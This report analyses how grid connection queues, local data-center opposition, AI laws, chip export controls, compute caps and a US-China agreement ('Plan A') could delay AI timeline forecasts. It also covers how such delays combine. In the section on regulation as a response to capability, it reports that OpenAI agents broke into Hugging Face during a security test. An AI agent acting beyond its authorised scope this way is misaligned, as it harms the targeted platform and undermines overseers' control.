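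States share control over electricity, which limits how far federal rules can go. PJM had planned to cut power to large users that didn't bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM and other grid operators filed new proposals on November 16. PJM now wants to study new users and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on flexible demand, users that bring their own generating capacity, and clearer costs.

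If FERC approves a one-year review, a data center that enters it in mid-2027 would get its results in mid-2028, and the utility would then have to build any upgrades. The reforms are therefore unlikely to add much compute before 2029, but they could matter a good deal for forecasts that extend into the 2030s.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Beyond the Bottleneck* (2026) announces a study of more than 40 ways to connect large users faster. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a fast-track queue for power plants, so that developers with serious projects could get ahead of those who are only testing the market.

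### Moratoria and local opposition

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. That nearly matched the total for all of 2025. In the second quarter the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). For the third quarter, McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) cites the firm Relae's count of 16 outright cancellations worth $64 billion, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 projects and stopped four more through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

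These figures can't show whether opposition grew or shrank over the year, because Data Center Watch combines delayed projects with blocked ones and Relae counts only cancellations. The year-on-year rise in cancellations is better evidence that opposition has become more effective, though there were probably more projects to oppose too.

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order pauses new ones that need more than 50 MW while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air quality and climate goals. The pause lasts up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that large projects in the state, including data centers, were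 seeking more than 12 GW of grid connections at the time.

The order stopped a much smaller amount of construction, worth about $10 billion according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $14 billion per GW of server power, excluding computing equipment, so $10 billion would pay for less than 1 GW even if none of it went to computing equipment.

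Maine nearly became the first state to enact a pause on large data centers. Its legislature passed an 18-month pause on those above 20 MW, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after lawmakers refused to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay. Legislators in 14 states have introduced bills to restrict new data centers, but most restrictions in force are local.

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) calls this the largest wave of such votes on record. Voters favored restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some Ohio towns banned all data centers, while others banned only those using more than 25 MW, which is far less than a leading AI site uses. Each measure affects only the community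 that voted on it, and some in Illinois were advisory. But in an October poll, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers, so a statewide restriction there is plausible.

Planetizen, which published McLaren's article, also reports that some leading House Democrats have urged a national moratorium. The Trump administration has been pressing for faster grid connections, so it would probably oppose one.

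### Delayed, moved or canceled

A dispute over one site reduces the world's compute only if the chips meant for it cannot be installed elsewhere. Developers propose far more sites than they will build, and some of the canceled projects may never have had customers or financing. At $41 billion per GW, the $64 billion of projects canceled in the third quarter would have provided about 1.6 GW, or 4.6 GW if the $64 billion excludes computing equipment. Either amount is small compared with the 143.5 GW of pending requests to connect data centers in Texas alone.

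If a developer waits for a site to be approved, the compute planned for it arrives late unless the chips can go into another building. Moving to a new site may also cause a delay, but the new site can eventually provide just as much compute. Many US developers already favor the Midwest and the South, where Epoch AI finds more available natural gas and fewer regulatory obstacles. A ban in a New York suburb may therefore affect AI progress less than the same ban in rural Texas.

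Developers could move individual projects abroad, but moving the whole build-out would be difficult. The 30 GW that US AI data centers may need by late 2027 equals about 25% of Japan's power generation, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. A single 3.3 GW site, the largest that Epoch AI knew of when it made these comparisons, would take 2.5%, 5% and 9% respectively. The Gulf states are another option, but Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that the war in Iran could disrupt their investment in AI. The Institute for Progress argues that AI models developed outside the United States are harder to protect from theft. Data centers built abroad would still add to the world's compute, so moving them matters more for forecasts about American AI than for forecasts about AI worldwide.

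Even permanent cancellations cause only a limited delay if they remove a constant share of new capacity. Suppose local opposition blocked a fifth of the compute that companies would otherwise add worldwide each year, and nobody built replacements. A stock that had been tripling every year would end up a fifth smaller than planned, or about two and a half months behind. The delay would keep growing only if opponents blocked a larger share each year.

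A one-year national ban on starting new data centers would do more damage, but not immediately. Sites already under construction would keep opening for another year or two, so the ban would hardly delay a capability expected in 2027. After that, new compute would arrive up to a year late. Companies could reduce the delay by building abroad or, if the law allowed it, by expanding existing sites.

### China's power supply

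China has much more electricity available than the United States. 30 GW is 5% of US power generation but only 2.5% of China's. China connected 429 GW of new capacity to its grid in 2024, ten times as much as the United States, according to an analyst cited by the Delaware Valley Journal. Most of it was wind and solar, which run only part of the time, so the difference in usable electricity is less than tenfold.

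China's electricity supply hasn't given it a lead in computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Chinese companies have less access to advanced chips, partly because of US export controls, so faster grid connections would do little to close the gap in computing capacity.

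## Laws that restrict AI development, chips and release

A national law can slow every AI company in the country at once, while a refused permit stops only one data center. Most of the AI laws in force in late 2026 regulate what companies disclose and sell, so they have little effect on when a company first trains a given system. Some proposals would slow frontier training by years, and governments are probably most likely to adopt them when AI is advancing fastest.

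| Type of law | Effect on a forecast | Example | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and testing duties | Extra cost and weeks of delay | EU rules for general-purpose AI models | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Release restrictions | Later public access and less revenue, while internal progress may continue | China's rules for generative AI services | In force since 2023 |
| Chip export controls | Compute moves between countries | US limits on selling advanced chips to China | In force, though looser for some chips since January 2026 |
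| Compute caps and pauses | Slower frontier training | A minimum share of compute for serving customers | Proposal |

### Reporting and testing duties

The EU's AI Act took effect in stages, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) explains that providers must document their models, adopt copyright policies and publish summaries of their training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover, which would be about $1.5 billion for OpenAI at its current revenue.

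The EU has relaxed other parts of the law. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), members approved changes in June intended to make compliance easier while keeping the main provisions. The EU Council, which represents national governments, then gave final approval, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The changes postpone the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. High-risk uses include hiring and medical devices, so the postponement matters to employers and hospitals but has little effect on when a company trains a more capable model.

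California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety policies and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also summarize for the state any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of AI. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company like OpenAI, which earns that much in about ten minutes. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automating AI research. It also wants at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

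Duties like these push back a forecast date only slightly if companies can keep working while they comply. Suppose a law adds four weeks of testing before each release. If the company trains its next model in the meantime, every release comes four weeks late, but the delay doesn't grow. If a company that normally releases a model every six months had to finish testing before starting the next one, progress would slow by about 13%. Neither the EU nor California requires companies to stop development during testing.

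### Release restrictions and the choice of milestone

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require providers of public services that could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. But the measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese company can therefore train a model, and use it to improve the next one, before regulators approve either for release.

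Future Chinese rules might cover training as well as release. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. These standards could, however, mostly impose reporting duties.

The effect of a release restriction on a forecast depends on how the forecaster defines the milestone. A system can meet the Automated Coder milestone, for example, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it. If a company finished such a system in March 2028 and the law required nine months of government testing before release, the system would still meet the milestone in March, but the public would not get access until December. A forecaster who tracked only public models would underestimate how far AI had advanced.

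That gap between internal and public models can arise without any law. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

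A release restriction could speed up internal progress for a while. In an interview with Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute would make AI research about three times as fast, and a tenth as much would make it about a third as fast. By that rule, doubling research compute makes research about 1.4 times as fast. A company that split its compute evenly between research and customers could get that speed-up by moving all of it to research, until it ran out of money. An actual restriction would free less compute, because the company could keep selling its older models. The lost revenue would also reduce how many chips it could buy later.

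### Chip export controls

The US government restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and has changed the details several times. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Anthropic argues that the controls have been very successful, and that Chinese labs have kept close only through talent, loopholes and "distillation," the use of American models' outputs to train their own. Anthropic competes with those labs, so it has an interest in tight controls.

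Export controls matter much more for forecasts about China than for forecasts about the first system anywhere. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project still considered 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's compute. If lifting the controls doubled this to 24% and chipmakers couldn't increase production, everyone else's share would fall from 88% to 76%. If compute triples every year, the rest of the world would lose less than two months of growth, while China would gain about seven and a half months.

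This calculation leaves out longer-term effects. Controls may encourage China to build up its own chip industry, which would eventually add to the world's compute. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* identifies loaded assumptions in US policy, including that controls can confine Chinese AI competition to China's home market. If this is wrong, American companies could also lose foreign customers whose payments would have funded more compute.

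### Compute caps and pauses

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* responds with tentative proposals for domestic law. It argues that the government could already impose limits with little preparation, so a forecaster shouldn't assume such a law would take years to have any effect.

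The simplest proposal is a temporary pause, under which companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers and couldn't train new frontier models. They could still find more efficient ways to run existing models, and might stockpile training data in advance.

A less drastic version would reserve 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. Companies would have to publish their safety research, with limited exceptions. This would remove much of the incentive to disguise other work as safety research, since competitors would get the results too. Auditors inside the companies would check their compute use.

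The AI Futures Project can test such limits on its model's simulated training run, where a better algorithm improves the leading company's AI only after the company trains a system with it. With less compute, the company can run fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers, so it finds better algorithms more slowly. It then takes longer to train a system that uses them. The resulting system is weaker, so it helps less with the next round of research.

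In simulating the 70/25 rule, the project assumes that the limits start when the Automated Coder arrives. It also assumes that some of the safety research advances AI capabilities as much as using another 5% of the company's compute for capability research would. The company therefore has effectively 10% of its compute for capability research. If it previously used half its compute for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, this is a fivefold cut.

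Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, which is only a guess, implies that a fivefold cut in compute slows research by a factor of about 2.2. In one of the project's examples, the step from an Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at almost all mental work takes 1.5 years at full speed. Under the limits, it would take about 3.2 years, a delay of roughly 1.7 years. This delay is close to the time compute takes to grow fivefold when it triples every year, which is roughly 1.5 years.

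The start date determines which milestones the law delays. If the limits begin once the Automated Coder exists, they delay only later milestones. If they begin now, they mainly delay the Automated Coder and add less time to the step after it.

Another proposal would let companies use an AI for research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would have more effect when AI is improving quickly. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a nine-month-old model's horizon is less than a fifth as long as the newest model's. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the older model's horizon would be about two-fifths as long. The public could also get each model before the company can use it for research, which would reverse the usual order.

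The project's preferred long-term system works more like a license. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, and the company could continue only while the estimate stayed below a legal limit. Forecasters can't easily express this as a delay, because a company with convincing safeguards might continue almost at full speed while another had to stop.

Competition with China limits how long the United States would keep such rules on its own. The project puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. China relies heavily on American models and algorithms, so an American slowdown would slow China too. Domestic limits could therefore provide about a year of extra time, while an international agreement might provide years or decades.

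### Plan A as a worked case

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, illustrates how much an international agreement could delay AI development. In its main storyline, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best people at everything. As a result, companies build superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030.

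The project calls Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction," but presents the scenario's later events as predictions of what would happen if governments adopted the plan. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, report that the scenario's writers give Plan A or something like it a 5% to 20% chance.

A 5% to 20% chance of a ten-year delay adds six months to two years to the mean forecast date, but it may move the median much less. If a forecaster sees a 20% chance that an agreement delays superintelligence to 2040, the median becomes the date by which they would otherwise have given it a 62.5% chance of arriving. With a 5% chance of an agreement, that figure is about 53%.

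The plan depends on control over chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, explains that only a few companies design or manufacture advanced AI chips. The two governments would allow these companies to supply only licensed customers, and would use sales records to find chips already in use. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The chips they found would go to data centers that inspectors from both countries could visit.

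Some data centers would only serve customers, and limits on the bandwidth between their chips would make training there extremely inefficient. Companies would train new models at other sites and publish their research. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop, so an agreement signed without preparation would have to rely at first on cruder measures, such as switching off most chips.

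Plan A also shows why a forecast needs a precise milestone, since its headline delay of ten years applies only to superintelligence. The agreement lets AI improve during the early 2030s under a rising limit on capabilities, then pauses it at roughly the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s. AI that can do most office work therefore arrives years before superintelligence, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans in the scenario have jobs.

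Agreements can also collapse. *Introducing Plan A* compares the plan to nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted for decades before breaking down, and to the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which would make it a slower threat than a collapse.

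If companies keep adding chips during an agreement that later breaks down, the agreement delays AI by less time than it lasted. For example, if an agreement pauses progress for three years while compute triples annually, companies end up with 27 times as much compute, which by Kokotajlo's rule makes research almost five times as fast. A step that would have taken 18 months then takes under four, so the agreement delays it by less than two years. The delay might be longer than this because some experiments take a fixed amount of time however many chips a company has. If the agreement broke down, Plan A would have both countries destroy the data centers built since it was made, to prevent this catch-up.

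### Regulation as a response to capability

A forecast that gave regulation the same chance every year would put the delays in the wrong scenarios. Suppose a milestone becomes technically possible at the end of either 2028 or 2034, and a law that would delay it has a 10% chance of passing each year from 2027. The chance that the law passes in time is 19% in the fast scenario and 57% in the slow one, only because the slow scenario contains more years.

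But lawmakers respond to what AI does. If they start to act only as AI approaches the milestone, the chance might be 40% in both scenarios. The fixed rate would then underestimate the delay if AI advances quickly and overestimate it if AI advances slowly. A forecast that allows for the response should therefore move its earliest dates the most.

Events in 2026 fit this pattern. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that, after the employees' letter that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the idea that governments should be able to slow AI down. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, according to the Los Angeles Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

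AI also became a bigger issue in the November midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. It expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* argues that AI decided few votes outside some local races, but that strong AI legislation is now much more likely. However, laws about chatbots or electricity bills would hardly slow frontier training.

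The new Congress takes office in January 2027, and President Trump would still have to sign its bills unless Congress could override his veto. Any resulting law may come too late. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If it does, a law passed at the end of that year could delay only later AI development.

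Lifland and colleagues also call for an immediate industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If governments or companies took that advice, the milestone could arrive later than forecast, and the delay would be poor evidence that the forecasters had overestimated how fast AI was improving.

Lawmakers may also respond with milder measures. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. After assessing the employees' letter, they made 23 proposals that they think governments would have little reason to regret. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate the chance of any new law separately from the chance of one that limits frontier training.

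### Why laws may slow AI less than intended

National rivalry could lead a government to speed up AI. Epoch AI considered a US government project that pooled private companies' compute and spent as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. It estimated that by the end of 2027 the project could complete a training run about 500 times as large as any at the time of the analysis. At the usual fivefold annual growth, a 500-fold increase takes almost four years. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement argues that politicians worried about powerful AI companies might take them over. A takeover could slow AI or speed it up, depending on what the government did with the companies.

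Companies can also weaken laws before or after they pass. The AI Futures Project warns that companies would press risk assessors to declare their systems safe, and that a government could use subjective assessments to punish companies it disliked. Fixed compute shares are harder to manipulate, but they require auditors who can tell whether a company's reported customers are real. Lobbying doesn't always succeed, though. According to Transformer, the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterms.

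Companies can most easily avoid a law that covers only sales in one region. A company that dislikes the EU's rules can withhold a model from Europe and keep developing it in California. A US law on training would be harder to avoid, because the leading companies and much of their hardware are in the United States. They could rent data centers abroad, but the US government could extend the law to American companies' foreign operations or restrict chip exports to the host countries.

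Better algorithms would gradually weaken any fixed cap on training compute. Suppose compute for the largest runs had been growing fivefold a year while algorithms improved threefold, so that effective compute grew 15-fold. If a law froze the size of training runs and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress that used to take a year would take about two and a half years. Bengio and colleagues report algorithmic gains of two- to sixfold a year, and across that range it would take between 1.9 and 3.3 years. The cap would slow AI more if it also covered experiments, since companies need those to find better algorithms.

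Falling costs also make a cap harder to enforce. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) projected that the cost of training a model of a given capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would then cost $1 million, and regulators would have to watch thousands of possible developers instead of a few.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. For the higher threshold of 10^26, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects an increase from about ten models in 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. Regulators could instead cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which would add only about 14 to 16 models a year. But that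 threshold would rise as training runs grew, so models as powerful as today's would eventually fall below it.

Training compute may also be the wrong quantity to regulate. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation relies on the assumption that progress comes mainly from scaling up pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the compute used to run it. A company could therefore stay under a cap on training compute and still improve its AI by giving it better tools and more time to work on each problem.

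Readers disagree about how much this would undermine Plan A. One reader who replied to the AI Futures Project thinks researchers will probably discover an algorithm that can produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, so limits on large data centers can't prevent it for long. Another considers this unlikely because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute. Plan A would deliberately slow algorithmic research while letting compute grow. One contributor to the scenario would instead restrict compute heavily and accept some algorithmic progress, and thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years on its own.

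## How to combine the constraints and how far the dates move

A credit squeeze, a slow grid connection and a new law can all delay the same AI milestone, and a forecaster has to combine their effects into a single change of date. Few published models do this directly, but several forecasters have reported how far their dates moved when they changed an assumption. These reports give a rough idea of how much money and construction matter compared with the technical questions.

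### Published sensitivity results

The table shows results for the AI Futures Model and the Full Takeoff Model. A plus sign means the change made the milestone later or the wait longer.

| Model and milestone | Change | Approximate effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, superhuman coder | Slower growth in compute and staff | +1 year |
| AI Futures Model, superhuman coder | Experiments require compute | +1 year |
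| AI Futures Model, superhuman coder | Early AI assistance speeds up research less | +2 years |
| AI Futures Model, superhuman coder | Other updated settings | +1 year |
| AI Futures Model, Automated Coder | Time horizon grows exponentially instead of faster | +5 years |
| Full Takeoff Model, AGI | More spending, AI automation and compute for running AI than in biological anchors | −10 years |
| Full Takeoff Model, from 20% to 100% of tasks | More detailed limits on human investment | +4 years |
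| Full Takeoff Model, from 20% to 100% of tasks | AI automates research and other work | −7 years |

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project explained why its new model gave later dates than the one behind AI 2027. With Lifland's median settings, the old model dated the superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, to January 2027, and the new one dated it to December 2031. Slower growth in compute and staff accounts for only one of those five years. The project got that year by replacing one growing series with another that grew more slowly, so it isn't an estimate of how long a crash would delay the milestone.

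The old model also assumed that only researchers' work improved algorithms, so a company with fewer chips would have found new methods just as quickly. Including compute for experiments as an input delayed the milestone by another year. This assumption determines how much investment affects the forecast. Because the two changes interact, slower compute growth might have delayed the milestone by more than a year if the project had made that change last.

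The five-year effect comes from Kokotajlo's settings. He prefers a time horizon that grows faster than exponentially, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. When he switched to exponential growth and kept his other settings, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. Much of that gap has since closed, because METR now reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, and Kokotajlo found that exponential growth with a doubling time of about four months would put the milestone in 2030.

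*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. Davidson's best guess is that this requires 10,000 times as much effective compute, or four tenfold steps. In a simple calculation with human investment alone, effective compute grows by 0.7 of a step a year at first, then by 0.4 once the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips. The transition then takes about eight years. Modelling investment more carefully and adding other bottlenecks lengthens it to 12 years, and including the effects of AI automation then shortens it to five.

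The technical uncertainty is larger than the effect of those bottlenecks. Davidson thinks the gap could be anywhere from one to eight tenfold steps. At half a step a year, closing it would take two to 16 years.

Davidson's median date for AGI is 2043, ten years earlier than the biological anchors method gives with the same training requirements. Higher spending, AI automation and the possibility of using huge amounts of compute to run AI systems each explain part of the difference, but his comparison doesn't separate their effects. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* includes an analysis of which settings matter most, though it calls that analysis "superficial."

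Compute and algorithms together can move the dates more than any row in the table suggests. When forecasters updated the Full Takeoff Model for faster progress in both, its median moved from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The AI Futures Project's one-year shift is therefore not good evidence that compute growth is unimportant.

GATE is harder to compare, because its best-known results concern investment and output. The *GATE* paper predicts that uncertainty about AI's returns will moderate investment and automation. Potlogea and Ho's pessimistic settings reduced modeled investment in 2025 from 24% to 15% of world output. If that reduced the compute stock in the same proportion, and the stock triples every year, compute would be about five months behind. The delay in GATE could be shorter, because its planner pays a steep premium for fast expansion and would cut the most expensive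 purchases first. But in a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub calls the model's assumptions about these costs controversial.

Kokotajlo's August 2026 calculation provides another comparison by extrapolating coding uplift to an Automated Coder. The alternative values below come from the AI Futures Project, except for the halved growth rate.

| Change to the calculation | Months to an Automated Coder |
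|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift is already 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey, instead of 2 | 13 |
| Uplift is only 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 |
| An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 32 instead of 20 | 25 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.6 months instead of every 5 | 15 |
| Uplift minus 1 grows half as fast | 42 |

Halving the growth of coding uplift delays the forecast date by 21 months. A lasting halving of compute growth would have roughly the same effect if uplift responded to it as the time horizon does. Uncertainty about how much AI helps engineers today produces a 31-month range in the forecast date. A forecaster could therefore improve this estimate at least as much by measuring that help better as by predicting the credit market.

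The wording of a question can matter more than either. Sarma and colleagues report that experts' estimates for the same milestone shift by 10 to 15 years depending on how a survey asks about it.

### Multiplying the chances of avoiding trouble

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimate the probability of avoiding each of several non-technical setbacks. They set a demanding milestone: AI must be able to do nearly all human work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, then multiply the probabilities.

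| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Problems that AI itself causes don't derail progress | 90% |
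| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The chances of avoiding each of the five possible derailments multiply to 38%. Assuming that none of them happens would raise the total only to 1.1%, so the total is low mostly because of the other steps, especially the 16% for running costs. A severe depression matters least of the five, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give it a 5% chance of preventing the milestone by 2043, compared with 30% each for regulation and war.

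One critic objected that the steps can compensate for one another. Very efficient algorithms, for example, would reduce the need for cheap chips. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five uncertain quantities will be above average by requiring every quantity to be above average. That gives one in 32, when the actual chance is one in two.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had used conditional probabilities because the steps are connected. Their 46% for chips and power would have been much lower if they hadn't assumed success in the earlier steps. This is a good answer to the charge that they treated the steps as independent, but a weaker one to the point about compensation. Conditional probabilities can represent compensation in principle, but the forecaster has to average over every way the earlier steps might have succeeded, whether narrowly or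 by a wide margin, and few people can do that by intuition.

The critic also asked why war should count as a failure when it would only make AGI harder to build. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that 70% is their estimate of the chance that no war delays AGI past 2043, not the chance of peace, and they think most wars wouldn't delay it that long. They agree that such events would matter much less if they didn't expect AGI so close to the deadline.

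A factor like this therefore can't be copied from one forecast to another. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a war that delays AGI by five years. If half of a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2043 falls in the last five years before that date, the war risk reduces the probability by 15%. If only a twentieth falls in those years, the reduction is 1.5%. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect an Automated Coder by about 2030, which makes arrival near 2043 a less natural assumption, though the 2043 milestone also requires robots.

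As the critic pointed out, the 70% is the forecast after considering war divided by the forecast before considering it. By that logic, a complete list would also include factors above one for events that could bring AGI forward, such as a government crash program.

### From a conditional forecast to an ordinary one

Estimating each delay in years avoids treating a late arrival as a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance of a downturn that delays arrival by 1.5 years and a 20% chance of legal limits that delay it by five. If the two are independent and their delays add, there are four possible outcomes.

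| Outcome | Probability | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 0 |
| Downturn only | 24% | 1.5 |
| Legal limits only | 14% | 5 |
| Both | 6% | 6.5 |

The mean delay is 1.45 years, but the median delay is zero, because no delay is more likely than not. It would be wrong to conclude that the median date stays where it was. Suppose that, without either setback, the milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, so the median is five years away. To find the ordinary chance that it arrives within five years, the forecaster subtracts each delay from the five years and looks up the original forecast for the time that remains:

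0.56 × 50% + 0.24 × 35% + 0.14 × 0% + 0.06 × 0% = 36%

The 35% is the chance that the milestone would have arrived within 3.5 years without a downturn. The next table shows the same calculation for other dates, alongside the result of multiplying the conditional forecast by the 56% chance of no delay.

| Arrival within | Conditional forecast | Ordinary forecast | Conditional forecast × 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
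| 2 years | 20% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 years | 50% | 36% | 28% |
| 8 years | 80% | 66% | 45% |

Multiplying causes little error in the two-year forecast, because hardly any delayed arrivals would still fall within two years, but the error is large by year eight.

The median date moves from five years away to about 6.4. This shift almost exactly equals the mean delay because the forecast is so spread out. If the forecaster had been sure that the milestone would arrive between 4.5 and 5.5 years from now, the median would have moved by only 0.4 years. AI forecasts are usually broad, so the mean delay is often the better guide to how far the median date moves.

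The same method works with published numbers. In August 2026 Halstead gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, assuming progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Adding the invented 20% chance of a five-year legal delay lowers the 2035 figure to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60%, or 76%. This reduction is probably too large, because the calculation assumes that the law would come in time to delay every Automated Coder, including one built next year.

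### Why delays often don't add

Only the binding constraint determines how far the date moves. If a loan is 18 months late and the grid connection is 12 months late, and both waits start at the same time, the site opens 18 months late, not 30.

When several limits slow compute growth at once, their delays can't be added together. A hundredfold increase in compute takes 4.2 years at threefold annual growth. Suppose lenders limit growth to twofold a year and utilities limit it to 2.5-fold. The lenders' limit alone would add 2.5 years and the utilities' limit alone 0.8 years. Together they would add only 2.5 years, because compute would never grow fast enough to reach the utilities' limit. Faster grid connections wouldn't shorten the delay until lenders allowed faster growth.

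A credit squeeze can also loosen the other constraints. Developers who can't raise money drop out of the grid queue, and chipmakers with fewer orders can deliver sooner and may cut prices. A forecaster who has estimated delays from scarce power and chips should reduce those estimates in any scenario with a financial crash.

Delays add up when one can't start until another has ended. If developers stop applying for grid connections during a downturn, they join the queue only after funding returns. Delays also add up if chipmakers cancel factories that would have opened during the recovery. A short funding squeeze is therefore more likely to overlap with other delays, while a long one could create new shortages.

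In the invented example, the downturn and the legal limits coincide in 6% of cases. If only the longer delay counts in those cases, the mean delay falls from 1.45 years to 1.36.

### How the risks are connected

Treating downturns and legal limits as independent was only a convenient assumption. If legal limits came only in a downturn, perhaps because a crash had turned the public against AI companies, the chance of no delay would rise from 56% to 70%. The mean delay would still be 1.45 years if the delays were added together, or 1.15 years if only the longer one counted. If downturns and legal limits never happened together, perhaps because politicians lost interest in AI after investors did, the chance of no delay would fall to 50%.

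It matters more whether delays come when AI is progressing quickly or slowly. The table again uses the forecast that is spread evenly over ten years, and applies one risk at a time, with the same overall probability in each row.

| Risk | Where it falls | Change in median date |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of a five-year legal delay | Equally likely in fast and slow scenarios | 1.0 years later |
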